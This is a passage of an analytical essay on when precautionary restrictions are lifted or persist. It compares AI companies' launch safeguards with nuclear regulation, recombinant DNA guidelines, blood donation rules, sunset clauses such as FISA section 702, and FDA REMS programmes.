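Legal and political exposure fits the pattern about as well. Lawsuits were a concern for both adult mode and the rules for teenagers, and Amazon faced national protests. As the account based on blame predicts, the restrictions that stayed in place or grew also protect people the public can easily picture, such as a child in an explicit chat or a man wrongly arrested. By contrast, Bing's rudeness and Gemini's historical errors embarrassed their makers but did little lasting harm to anyone.

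In these cases, demand and legal exposure mostly push in the same direction, so their effects can't be separated. Separating them would require a product that customers badly want but that could also get the company into serious legal trouble. Fable 5 and Sol come closest. Both companies wanted to sell their models and the government stood in the way, but each model reached the public in under three weeks, with strict safeguards still in place.

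The size of the danger is the worst explanation for the timing. Sol could do far more serious damage than GPT-2, yet OpenAI opened Sol to everyone in 13 days and took nine months to do the same with GPT-2. OpenAI can fairly say that it had much better safeguards and testing in 2026, and that it can reverse Sol's release but not GPT-2's. But the danger of each model alone would not have predicted which restrictions ended sooner.

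### Why six out of nine is not a base rate

Companies loosened six of the nine restrictions in the table, but that doesn't mean the next promise has a two-thirds chance of coming true.

The known cases are only those that somebody wrote about, which can bias the sample. Companies usually announce when they lift a restriction but not when they leave one in place. Suppose that companies impose 100 restrictions and lift 30. If the public hears about 24 of the 30 that were lifted and 7 of the 70 that weren't, then 77% of the known cases will be lifted restrictions, when the true figure is 30%. The bias can also run the other way, because journalists like to report broken promises. Adult mode, for example, got a lot of coverage even though the feature never existed.

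The cases are also few and related. Even if the nine were a random sample, six successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 93%. OpenAI accounts for five of the nine cases, so the results partly reflect the habits of one company, which has changed a lot since 2019.

The tally also depends on what is counted. Microsoft raised Bing's caps at least four times, which could count as one success or four. Adult mode may still launch. Fable 5 counts as loosened, although most professional biologists are still waiting. The worst problem is that the tally counts every loosening as a good result, though breaking the promise was probably the better decision for adult mode.

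To calculate a reliable base rate, someone would need to list restrictions at launch, before knowing how any of them turned out, and track them for a fixed period. For each restriction, they would also need to record what the company knew about the danger when it decided to loosen the restriction or wait.

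## Regulatory ratchets, and restrictions that did come off

Governments have been imposing and lifting precautions for much longer than AI companies have. Many people who study regulation think that rules tighten easily after a scare and rarely loosen, a pattern they call a ratchet.

### What makes a rule a ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs set out the best-known version of the idea in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government in the 20th century. In his account, government grows slowly in normal times, expands suddenly in a war or depression, and then shrinks, but stays above the level it would have reached at its earlier pace of growth. According to Econlib's *Government Growth*, the end of each world war reversed much of the wartime expansion, but some of it survived in laws and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second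 World War.

Higgs calls growth in government a ratchet only if the gap lasts. If government returned to its old path after ten years, the crisis would have caused only a long delay. Similarly, an AI company that loosens a restriction two years late is different from one that never loosens it.

Higgs's comparison with the earlier trend doesn't quite work for safety rules, since a rule may rightly stay strict while the danger remains. It makes more sense to compare the rule with what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a strictness of 2 out of 10, then 8 after an accident, then 3 once engineers understand what went wrong. A regulator who follows the evidence goes from 2 to 8 to 3, while one who goes from 2 to 8 to 7 and stays there has a ratchet. If the evidence still supports 8, keeping the rule at 8 is not a ratchet, however burdensome it is.

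Growth alone does not show a ratchet either. The Independent Institute, which published a symposium on Higgs's book, reports that the US federal government had 1.9 million employees in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024. But the population more than doubled, so the number of federal employees per 10,000 people fell from about 126 to about 88. Counts of rules can mislead in the same way if there are more new technologies to regulate.

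### Why a rule may outlast its reason

A rule usually benefits some people. Tenants in rent-controlled flats have a lot to lose if the control ends, while the people who would otherwise have moved in don't know who they are. An AI company may create a similar small group when it gives vetted organisations looser safeguards, because their advantage lasts only while everyone else is restricted.

Higgs thought interest groups were only part of the explanation, and put more weight on habit. People who live under an emergency rule find that they can bear it, and officials get better at running it, while nobody learns how to manage without it. Critics object that Higgs builds his own view of government into this account, but the lack of learning is a problem whatever one's politics. When a restriction applies to everyone, there is no unrestricted group to compare with. If accidents stop, nobody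 can tell from the accident figures whether the rule is working or the danger has passed.

Officials who lift a rule also risk more blame than those who leave it alone, and staff turnover makes them even more cautious. For example, an engineer who required a second valve in 1975 knew which failure she wanted to prevent. If her successor finds the requirement in a manual without the reason, the safe choice is to keep it.

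### Did safety rules price out nuclear power?

Nuclear power is a standard example of a ratchet. Critics say US regulators kept adding safety requirements in the 1970s until new reactors cost too much to build.

Nuclear regulation got heavier. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, measured how long regulators took to review applications to build reactors. Applications that got a permit before July 1971 took 14 months on average. That month, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a court ruled that the regulator had to write its own environmental impact statements. Applications filed after the ruling took 33 months. Reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling was not the only cause.

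Nuclear regulators also published more guides to acceptable design and construction. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a 1981 study by Charles Komanoff that counted 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. The changes often applied to plants already under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

However, Benson points out that the guides were not binding, and that many of the early ones may have explained existing rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor safety in 1975, also withdrew a substantial number of guides in 1981, 1991 and 2010. Benson's impression is that its staff reviewed old guides periodically, without any particular prompting. Reviews of operating licences grew longer through the 1970s but became shorter in the 1980s, although by then nobody was proposing new reactors.

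The cost of building nuclear plants rose sharply, but safety rules explain only part of the increase. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines the containment building, an airtight structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The paper attributes about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interrupting the work. Another 30% or so came from research and development, mainly a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The rest came from falling productivity that safety rules did not directly cause. In interviews, skilled workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules.

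The 30% figure depends on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change, and safety was also one of the aims of the new design. The containment building's direct costs were only 3–4% of a whole plant's cost, and the costs of other parts may have changed for different reasons. Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that regulation alone priced reactors out of the market.

A rule that raises costs can still be worth having. Benson found that when a reactor's operating licence took 1% longer to review, the reactor later had about 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents per month. He warns that his method can't show that the longer review caused the drop, and the incidents were low-level. But if slower reviews caught real defects, the delay made reactors somewhat safer. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, concedes that nobody knows whether the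 extra rules were cost-effective. The tightening is well documented, but there is much less evidence that it went beyond what the danger justified.

### A brake on tightening

Since 1985, the NRC has had a rule that limits backfits, which are changes it demands of a plant after approving it, such as a new pump or procedure. A federal appeals court struck down the first version in 1987 because it did not stop the NRC from considering cost when setting the minimum level of safety, and the NRC replaced it in 1988. The current rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Backfitting*, requires the NRC to show that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the cost. The NRC can skip this test if a plant needs the change to comply with its licence or to protect the public adequately, or if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate protection.

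The backfit rule makes it harder for the NRC to tighten requirements, but it doesn't encourage the NRC to loosen them and has no procedure for removing old ones. Its cost test exempts backfits that the NRC imposed before 21 October 1985, so the requirements of the 1970s, which critics complain about most, never had to pass it. The NRC may consider whether a new backfit is interim or final, but even an interim one needs no end date.

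An AI company could apply a similar test to its own safeguards. The extra cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026 might have failed it, since the company's own evaluations suggested that weaker models could already do what the classifier blocked. But Anthropic was trying to get the model back on the market, and a government could have avoided the test altogether by calling the classifier necessary for adequate protection.

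### Loosening the radiation rules

In July 2026, the NRC proposed dropping a 50-year-old radiation safety principle. Nuclear plants, hospitals and others who use radioactive material must obey fixed dose limits and keep doses below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the NRC would replace ALARA with specific duties that increase with the expected dose, while keeping the main limits.

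The proposal came after President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. New evidence about radiation doesn't explain it. Three petitions in February 2015 asked the NRC to abandon the linear model, and it refused in August 2021. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agency still considered the model the most appropriate one available in 2026.

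The NRC argues that the problem is how people apply ALARA, and that operators have often kept reducing doses without a reasonable stopping point. The proposal gives $5,200 as an example of a reasonable amount to spend to spare one person one rem (a unit of radiation dose). The NRC says operators' own benchmarks are generally much higher. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that ALARA already lets operators weigh costs, and that the NRC should improve it instead of abolishing it.

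Researchers may never get better evidence about low doses of radiation. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, or about 2,000 in a group of 10,000. If everyone in that group received one extra rem, the linear model predicts roughly five more deaths. Chance alone typically moves the total by about 40 in either direction, so a study of this group could not detect five extra deaths, and neither side can use death counts to settle the argument.

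The expected savings are small for a rule that critics blame for holding back an industry. The NRC estimates that its proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year, or roughly $100,000 per power reactor if reactors got all of it. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, which may include faster design of new reactors. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), existing operators could also keep their current programmes, so some of the caution may remain after the change.

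Removing one safeguard can also weaken the case for leaving another loose. An international commission recommends limiting workers' radiation doses to an average of 2 rem a year, but the US limit is 5. The NRC had decided against matching the lower limit partly because workers already received less than 2. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that average doses had stayed well below the cap with ALARA in place, and that the United States may need to align with the international limit if ALARA is removed. AI safeguards can depend on one another in the same way. If a company loosens a classifier because its model reliably refuses harmful requests, it should reconsider that decision when a new model refuses fewer of them.

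### Recombinant DNA, 1976 to 1982

Biologists were much faster to get rid of many restrictions they had asked for themselves. In 1974, a group led by Paul Berg called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people, though nobody knew how likely that was.

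In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US biomedical research, issued strict guidelines. They banned six kinds of experiment and assigned most others to one of four levels of containment. The lowest, P1, was an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good working practices, and the highest, P4, was a sealed facility suitable for the deadliest germs. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH promised to review the guidelines at least once a year.

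In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most of these researchers used. They concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, partly because it colonises the human gut so poorly. The NIH published a draft revision of its guidelines that September, held public hearings, and issued looser guidelines in December 1978. These exempted several classes of experiment and lowered the containment level for many others. In January 1980, the NIH moved most work with K-12 to the lowest containment level.

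The NIH first relaxed its rules about 18 months after the Falmouth meeting, before it published the results of its most direct test of the danger in March 1979. In that test, researchers put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Bacteria with one copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Critics pointed out that some other preparations, with two copies, did cause infections when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself.

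Many of the usual obstacles to loosening the rules were missing. The scientists who wanted change knew why the rules existed, were hampered by them every day, and could produce evidence themselves. But they had a conflict of interest, since many of the experts judging the danger wanted to do the experiments. The government partly addressed this in 1978 by adding more members of the public to the NIH's advisory committee. Congress had considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. A law would probably have been harder to revise than the guidelines.

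Relaxing the rules in steps also improved the evidence. Two years without illness under strict containment proved little, because the containment might have prevented it. Two years without illness in ordinary laboratories was more reassuring. Still, the NIH did not drop the guidelines altogether, and in 1982 its advisory committee rejected a proposal to make them voluntary.

### Blood donation by gay and bisexual men, 1985 to 2023

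Thousands of Americans caught HIV from transfusions and other blood products in the early 1980s. In 1985, the FDA told blood banks to turn away any man who had had sex with another man since 1977, even once. The FDA first relaxed that rule 30 years later.

| Date | Rule for men who have sex with men | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Indefinite exclusion | HIV infections from blood |
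| December 2015 | Wait 12 months after last sex with a man | Years of criticism, and data from abroad |
| April 2020 | Wait 3 months | Blood shortage in the pandemic |
| May 2023 | Same questions as every other donor | Experience abroad and a US study of donors' risk |

Blood banks test every donation, so a waiting period mainly protects patients against infections too recent for the test to detect. Early tests could miss an infection for weeks. Genetic tests, which US blood banks began using in 1999, can detect HIV about 10 days after infection. A 12-month wait is about 36 times that long. For a man who last had sex with another man in 1980, a lifetime ban added almost no protection. It might still help against a laboratory mistake or an unknown virus, which is why some experts wanted a wide safety margin.

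The main US blood banking organisations told the FDA in 2006 that the lifetime ban no longer had a scientific justification, and proposed a 12-month deferral instead. Australia had already made that change between 1996 and 2000. In a 2010 study, Clive Seed and colleagues compared five-year periods before and after the change. Australian blood services had found 24 HIV-positive donations among about 4 million before, and 24 among about 5 million after. Also in 2010, a US advisory committee called the lifetime ban suboptimal but recommended keeping it while researchers studied the alternatives.

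The FDA's first relaxation came nine years after the blood banks asked for it and 16 years after the better tests arrived. Part of that delay was reasonable, because the Australian results took time to collect. But officials also remembered the infections of the 1980s, and any extra risk would fall on patients rather than on the men who wanted to donate.

A crisis then produced the second relaxation, although in Higgs's account crises tighten rules. In spring 2020, the pandemic forced blood drives across the country to close. Hospitals were running short of blood, which made the downside of the restriction obvious, and on 2 April the FDA cut the wait to three months.

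In the US, Eduard Grebe and colleagues estimated that new HIV infections among first-time donors went from 2.62 per 100,000 person-years before the earlier 12-month rule to 2.85 after it, a difference well within the range of chance. That was reassuring about the 12-month wait, but the study did not test a shorter one. The FDA could look to Britain for evidence on a three-month wait, which Britain had introduced in 2017.

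The 2023 blood donation policy screens donors by their recent behavior rather than by who they are. Anyone who has had a new sexual partner or multiple partners in the past three months, and has had anal sex in that time, must wait three months to donate. The change resembles making a classifier more accurate, because the policy now admits many gay men in stable relationships and turns away some heterosexual donors who could have given blood before. People who take drugs to prevent HIV still have to wait, because the drugs can cause tests to miss an infection.

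### How often agencies change rules after reviewing them

Both cases are well known because the rules changed, so they can't show how often that happens. Studies of retrospective review, in which an agency re-examines a rule already in force, provide broader evidence.

In 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews of their rules since 2001. Reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while reviews that agencies chose to do led to changes more often. In 2014, the GAO looked at 246 reviews that agencies had completed after President Obama ordered them to re-examine their rules. More than 90% had led to changes or planned changes.

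That figure is weaker evidence against a ratchet than it appears, because the agencies had largely chosen which rules to review. If an agency with 1,000 rules reviews 20 that it already wants to change and changes 18, then 90% of its reviews lead to change, but it has changed only 1.8% of its rules. The GAO's count also included clarifications, and a revision can make a rule stricter. Neither report compared the rules with the evidence of danger, so neither could show whether the rules had become too strict.

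In *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), Wendy Wagner and colleagues traced rule revisions, including those made outside formal reviews, at three federal agencies that regulate pollution, workplace safety and communications. They found that agencies often revise rules voluntarily, partly because affected businesses and other groups press them to. That pressure may help explain why biologists waited 18 months after the Falmouth meeting for their restrictions to be eased, and blood donors waited nine years after the blood banks' request. The biologists had seats on the committee that advised on their restrictions, while the excluded donors had far less influence over theirs.

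## Sunset clauses: what happens when a restriction has an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, which shifts the burden to those who want to keep the rule. The FDA's 1985 restriction on blood donation by gay and bisexual men had no expiry date, so men who wanted to donate had to persuade the FDA to change a rule that would otherwise have stayed in force indefinitely. With an expiry date, the FDA would have had to act to keep the restriction.

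### Three devices that share a name

People use the word "sunset" for at least three arrangements:

1. Automatic expiry. The rule ends on a set date and includes no procedure for extending it, so anyone who wants to keep it has to start again with a new rule.
2. Expiry unless renewed. The rule also ends on a set date, but a named body can extend it first, often with a single vote.
3. A duty to review. Someone must re-examine the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force whatever the review finds, and even if nobody carries it out.

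*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) uses "sunset" for laws that expire unless the legislature extends them. *Sunrises without Sunsets* (McKinley) uses it for laws that require periodic review of why a law or agency should still exist, which may leave that law or agency in place. AI companies have used both approaches. OpenAI committed to a review when it promised to discuss its GPT-2 policy again after six months. Amazon's pause on police use of its face recognition was set to end after one year, but Amazon extended it.

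| | If nobody acts | Who has to act | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The rule ends | Supporters, who need a new rule | The rule ends while the danger remains |
| Expiry unless renewed | The rule ends | Supporters, who need a renewal | The same, or renewal out of habit |
| Duty to review | The rule stays | Opponents, who need a repeal | The rule stays after the danger has gone |

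The first two are hard to tell apart in the US Congress, where extending a law takes another law. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens by default, but that the default matters a great deal because passing any law is so difficult. The first Congress debated this over a tax on imports. Some members thought an expiry date unnecessary, since a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal. With an expiry date, either house can instead end the law by refusing to renew it.

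An AI company can change its rules much more easily than Congress can. But if its safety, legal and product teams must all agree to a change, any team that prefers the default can get it by blocking the change.

### Arguments for and against temporary rules

The US Constitution lets Congress fund the army for at most two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that this limit would force lawmakers to reconsider whether the country needed a standing army, and would give opponents a regular chance to warn the public. Gersen thinks the same reasoning applies to laws about newly recognised risks. Lawmakers who act just after a shock know little about the danger and may overestimate it, and an expiry date makes them reconsider the law when they know more.

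Gersen also sees weaknesses in Hamilton's argument, since a temporary law may be easier to pass in the first place and lawmakers may examine it less closely when they renew it. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) separates the use of temporary laws as a regulatory tool from their political uses. A company that calls a strict launch restriction temporary may benefit in both ways, by learning from the results and by facing fewer objections from customers.

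The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás supports temporary rules in a narrower set of cases. Her *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Fernandes Da Silva Ranchordas, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may give people more legal certainty in the long run, because laws keep up with society. *The Innovation State* (2015) recommends sunset clauses, sunrise clauses (which delay the start of a rule) and experimental regulations for cases where regulators doubt which rules are best, "and not the risks to public health or safety".

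That qualification makes her position more cautious than Gersen's. An AI launch restriction usually involves both kinds of doubt, since the company is unsure how dangerous the model is and exactly where its classifier should draw the line. Ranchordás's argument supports an expiry date for the exact position of the line much better than for the whole restriction.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, rejects most of the case for sunset clauses. She argues that they tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, reply that her argument is compelling for tax law but that she applies it too broadly. Evidence has not settled the dispute. Bar-Siman-Tov noted in 2017 that scholars had written a lot of theory about temporary laws but few empirical studies.

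### Three expiry dates, three outcomes

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005. After an intense debate and a short extension, it made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006. The Senate had passed the original act 98–1 and approved the renewal 89–10, so the vote had changed little in four years.

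Congress gave the other two provisions a new expiry date. One of them let the government demand business records, and in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The next deadline, in June 2015, helped force Congress to address the issue, and Congress ended the bulk collection. It let the provision lapse in March 2020. The 14 permanent provisions had no deadlines that would bring them back before Congress.

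A temporary British counterterrorism law lasted a quarter of a century. The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge, and at first Parliament had to renew it every six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 took over. Bombings continued for most of that time, so the renewals may simply have reflected the danger. The danger explains the permanent law a little less well, because that law came two years after the peace agreement in Northern Ireland, although it also covered terrorism from abroad.

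The US ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" did expire. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit and exempted weapons that people already owned, so it had less time to work than it might seem. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52–47 to attach a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then rejected the whole bill 90–8. The ban ended that September. Without an expiry date it would probably have survived, because its opponents would have struggled to get a repeal through a Senate where a majority had voted to keep it.

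### Section 702 and the deadline of April 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from communications companies, without a court order for each person. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collection for the Americans' messages without a warrant.

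Congress gave section 702 an expiry date in 2008 and a new one at every renewal. Congress has generally changed the law through these renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in the 2024 renewal. Some of them restricted the FBI's searches, but others expanded surveillance, for example by adding drug trafficking to the subjects agencies could investigate.

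The 2024 renewal set the next expiry for 20 April 2026. That month, Republican defections defeated extensions of five years and 18 months, as WRVO's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reported. On the last Friday before the deadline, the House agreed by voice vote to a ten-day extension, according to PBS News' *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026), and more votes followed.

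| Date (2026) | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Ten-day extension | House agreed without a recorded vote |
| 29 April | Three-year renewal with some new limits | House passed it 235–191, but it failed to get through the Senate |
| 30 April | Extension to 12 June | House passed it 261–111, after the Senate had approved it |
| 5 June | Motion to advance another extension | Senate blocked it 47–52 |
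| 11 June | Short extension without changes | House rejected it 198–218 |

The three-year renewal failed because Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that by June, many Democrats who had long supported the programme opposed extending it because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting intelligence director. Republican opponents mainly wanted a warrant requirement, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Nobody had shown that foreign threats had diminished. The dispute over Pulte still mattered for safety, because the danger of a surveillance power depends partly on who controls it.

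Section 702 expired on 12 June, but collection continued. The law keeps existing court orders in force until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). A court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, and the last day of that approval is 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, unless Congress acts, agencies will generally need to show a court probable cause for each target, and they had 349,823 targets in 2025.

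This grace period prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but it probably made the deadline less urgent. Even before the effects of the final House vote were clear, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee guessed that the programme would "probably continue". In mid-November, Congress had still not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

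The deadline gave critics some leverage to demand information. In April, Senator Ron Wyden obtained a deal to declassify a secret court opinion within 15 days of the extension, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). By early December, the court's March order was still unpublished.

The available statistics did not settle much either. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. CyberScoop found that supporters and critics disagreed about how to interpret the numbers. The counts don't show whether the remaining searches were justified or whether the searches no longer being made would have caught anyone.

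### Expiry dates for whole agencies

US states have tried putting expiry dates on government bodies such as licensing boards. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states had one within five years. Typically, a committee must review the board, which then closes unless the legislature votes to continue it.

Counts of the results are incomplete. Texas, which began in 1977 and has one of the most active programmes, had abolished roughly 40 agencies outright by the early 2020s and merged about 50 others or moved their work elsewhere. It reviews 20 to 30 agencies every two years, which implies over 500 reviews, so fewer than one in ten led to abolition. The reviews may still have been more than a formality, because a state may need most of its agencies, and Texas changed many of those it kept. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly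 because the reviews took so much time and money.

### Renewal by habit, or expiry regardless of danger

Critics of sunset clauses object that renewal becomes routine, so the clause achieves nothing. They also object that the rule may end on its date even if the danger is as great as ever.

British terrorism law is the best evidence here that renewal can become routine, and the assault weapons ban is the best evidence that a restriction can expire regardless of danger. Section 702 partly supports both objections, since Congress renewed it repeatedly for almost 18 years and then let it expire during a dispute over an appointment. But Congress revised the law when renewing it, so the renewals were not a mere formality. A deadline can force a decision but can't supply evidence, and a legislature that has no evidence by that date will decide on other grounds. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's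 *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* treats reviews as central to whether sunset clauses in emergency laws work.

Very short deadlines can make this worse. In 2026, Congress gave itself ten days and then six weeks to settle a warrant dispute that had lasted almost two decades. An AI company that renewed a restriction every two weeks would likewise spend its time on renewals without learning much between them.

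*After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can also change behaviour that never depended on enforcement, and that the change may last after the law expires. For example, biologists who gave up on Fable 5 in June may not have come back in August to check whether it would answer their questions.

### An expiry date on a safety measure

Automatic expiry is riskier for a safety measure than for most other rules, because the protection disappears if nobody acts. A restriction may lapse because the tests went well, but it may also lapse because the tests never took place or the people responsible for them had left.

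In the earlier example of a strict launch, lifting the restriction after the first period was worth 10 if the model was safe (a 75% chance) and −50 if it was dangerous. Lifting it without checking therefore lost 5 on average, while keeping it gained and lost nothing. The default takes effect when nobody acts on the evidence, so it should be whatever the company would choose without new evidence, which in this example is to keep the restriction.

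The answer can be different for the safety margin alone. Suppose the company splits its restriction into a core that covers dangerous requests and a safety margin of extra strictness around it. Lifting the margin is worth 6 if the model is safe and −14 if it is dangerous, while lifting the core is worth 4 or −36. These add up to the original 10 and −50. Without new evidence, lifting the margin gains 1 on average and lifting the core loses 6, so only the margin should expire by default.

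| What expires unless renewed | Company always acts on the evidence | Acts half the time | Never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole restriction | 7.5 | 1.25 | −5 |
| Nothing | 7.5 | 3.75 | 0 |
| The safety margin only | 7.5 | 4.25 | 1 |

If the company always acts on what it learns, an expiry date makes no difference. The less reliable the company is, the more the default matters, and an expiry date on the whole restriction soon becomes the worst option. But the advantage of letting the margin expire is fairly small and depends on the numbers. If the loss from lifting the margin from a dangerous model were 20 instead of 14, the company should keep the margin by default too. That could easily be true for biological weapons. The table also assumes that the company checks before renewing. If it extended the margin every time out of habit, users would be no better off than with a permanent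 restriction.

For Fable 5, a sunset clause might have allowed questions about symptoms and blood tests from a set date unless Anthropic gave a reason for further delay, while requests for help with dangerous viruses stayed blocked. Anthropic would have had to record at launch which blocks it considered excessive, because otherwise it could later say that every block it wanted to keep was part of the core restriction. It would also have had to test the narrower restrictions against jailbreaks before the date.

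The expiry date would also have to apply to later models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, so a six-month restriction on Fable 5 would have expired after many users had switched to the newer model. If the six months started again with each new model, the restriction could last for years without expiring. But a new model may also be more dangerous, and if tests confirmed that, it would be a good reason to extend the restriction.

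The damage from an expiry also depends on which protections remain. When the last orders under section 702 run out, agencies can still ask a court to approve individual targets. If a classifier expires, account monitoring and the model's trained refusals remain, though the refusals were slightly weaker in Fable 5.1 than in Fable 5.

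## How restrictions on medicines are relaxed after approval

In the United States, restrictions on risky medicines have a review schedule but usually no expiry date. They stay in force until the FDA finds that patients no longer need them. The FDA has made many such decisions, and for some it has published detailed evidence about the medicine's danger and the burden of the restriction.

### From approval to restriction

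A company that wants to sell a new drug must first show in clinical trials that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. These trials typically involve hundreds or a few thousand patients, so they can easily miss a harm that affects one patient in 5,000. They can also miss a harm that takes years to appear. Requiring larger trials would make patients who need the drug wait, so the FDA often approves the drug and manages the remaining uncertainty afterwards.

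The FDA can require a boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label. It informs doctors and patients but doesn't stop anyone from prescribing the drug. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to investigate a particular risk once the drug is on sale, in what is called a postmarket study.

A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) can restrict who gets a drug. Congress created these programmes in 2007 (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts*). The simplest ones only require the manufacturer to supply a leaflet called a medication guide. Stricter ones work much like trusted access to an AI model. They may require doctors to train and register, pharmacists to check a blood test before handing over the drug, or patients to join a registry. According to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*,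 59 of the 63 programmes active in May 2023 had stricter requirements like these.

### Who can ask for a change, and what the FDA must find

Either the manufacturer or the FDA can propose changing a REMS, and the FDA can remove some or all of its conditions, according to RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*. The manufacturer must assess whether the REMS is working, usually 18 months, three years and seven years after approval. Doctors and patients cannot change a REMS directly, but they can petition the FDA and speak at its public meetings.

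The FDA can end a REMS programme only if it concludes that the programme is no longer necessary to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A dangerous drug can therefore lose its REMS if doctors would manage the danger equally well without one. The FDA doesn't have to find that the drug is safer than it thought. The law also lets the FDA consider the burden on the health system.

In difficult cases, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts to examine the data in public and vote. It usually follows the committee's advice but doesn't have to.

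### How many restrictions end

By February 2024, the FDA had ended 245 REMS programmes, or nearly four in five. Eglovitch reported that 67 of the 312 programmes were still active that month.

That makes the FDA look more willing to lift restrictions than it is. *Don't sell out safety*, a paper that argues for keeping the programmes, reports that the FDA released 145 of 222 medicines from REMS requirements after a policy change in 2011. Many of the programmes that ended had only required a medication guide, according to FDA slides. Patients could still get the guide, so ending such a programme removed more paperwork than protection. Excluding those 145, about 100 of the remaining 167 programmes (60%) had ended. This figure is rough because one source counts medicines and the other counts programmes. Some programmes also end because a drug leaves the market or several manufacturers merge their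 programmes, and neither event is evidence of how dangerous the drug is.

Programmes are often changed without being ended. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Public Dashboard* reports over 700 modifications since 2008, though a modification can tighten or loosen a programme. No published figures separate the two or give the typical time before a programme ends.

The FDA often can't tell whether a programme works. In 2022, FDA staff examined the 26 active programmes that were at least seven years old. Nine were meeting their goals, four were partly meeting them and four were not. The FDA couldn't judge the other nine, mainly because it lacked data. HHS OIG's 2013 report *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* made a similar complaint.

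Postmarket studies should supply some of the missing evidence, but they are often slow. Steven Woloshin and colleagues followed 614 studies that the FDA had required of companies or agreed with them in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, just over half were complete and about a fifth hadn't started. Some had long schedules, so these figures don't show how many missed their deadlines.

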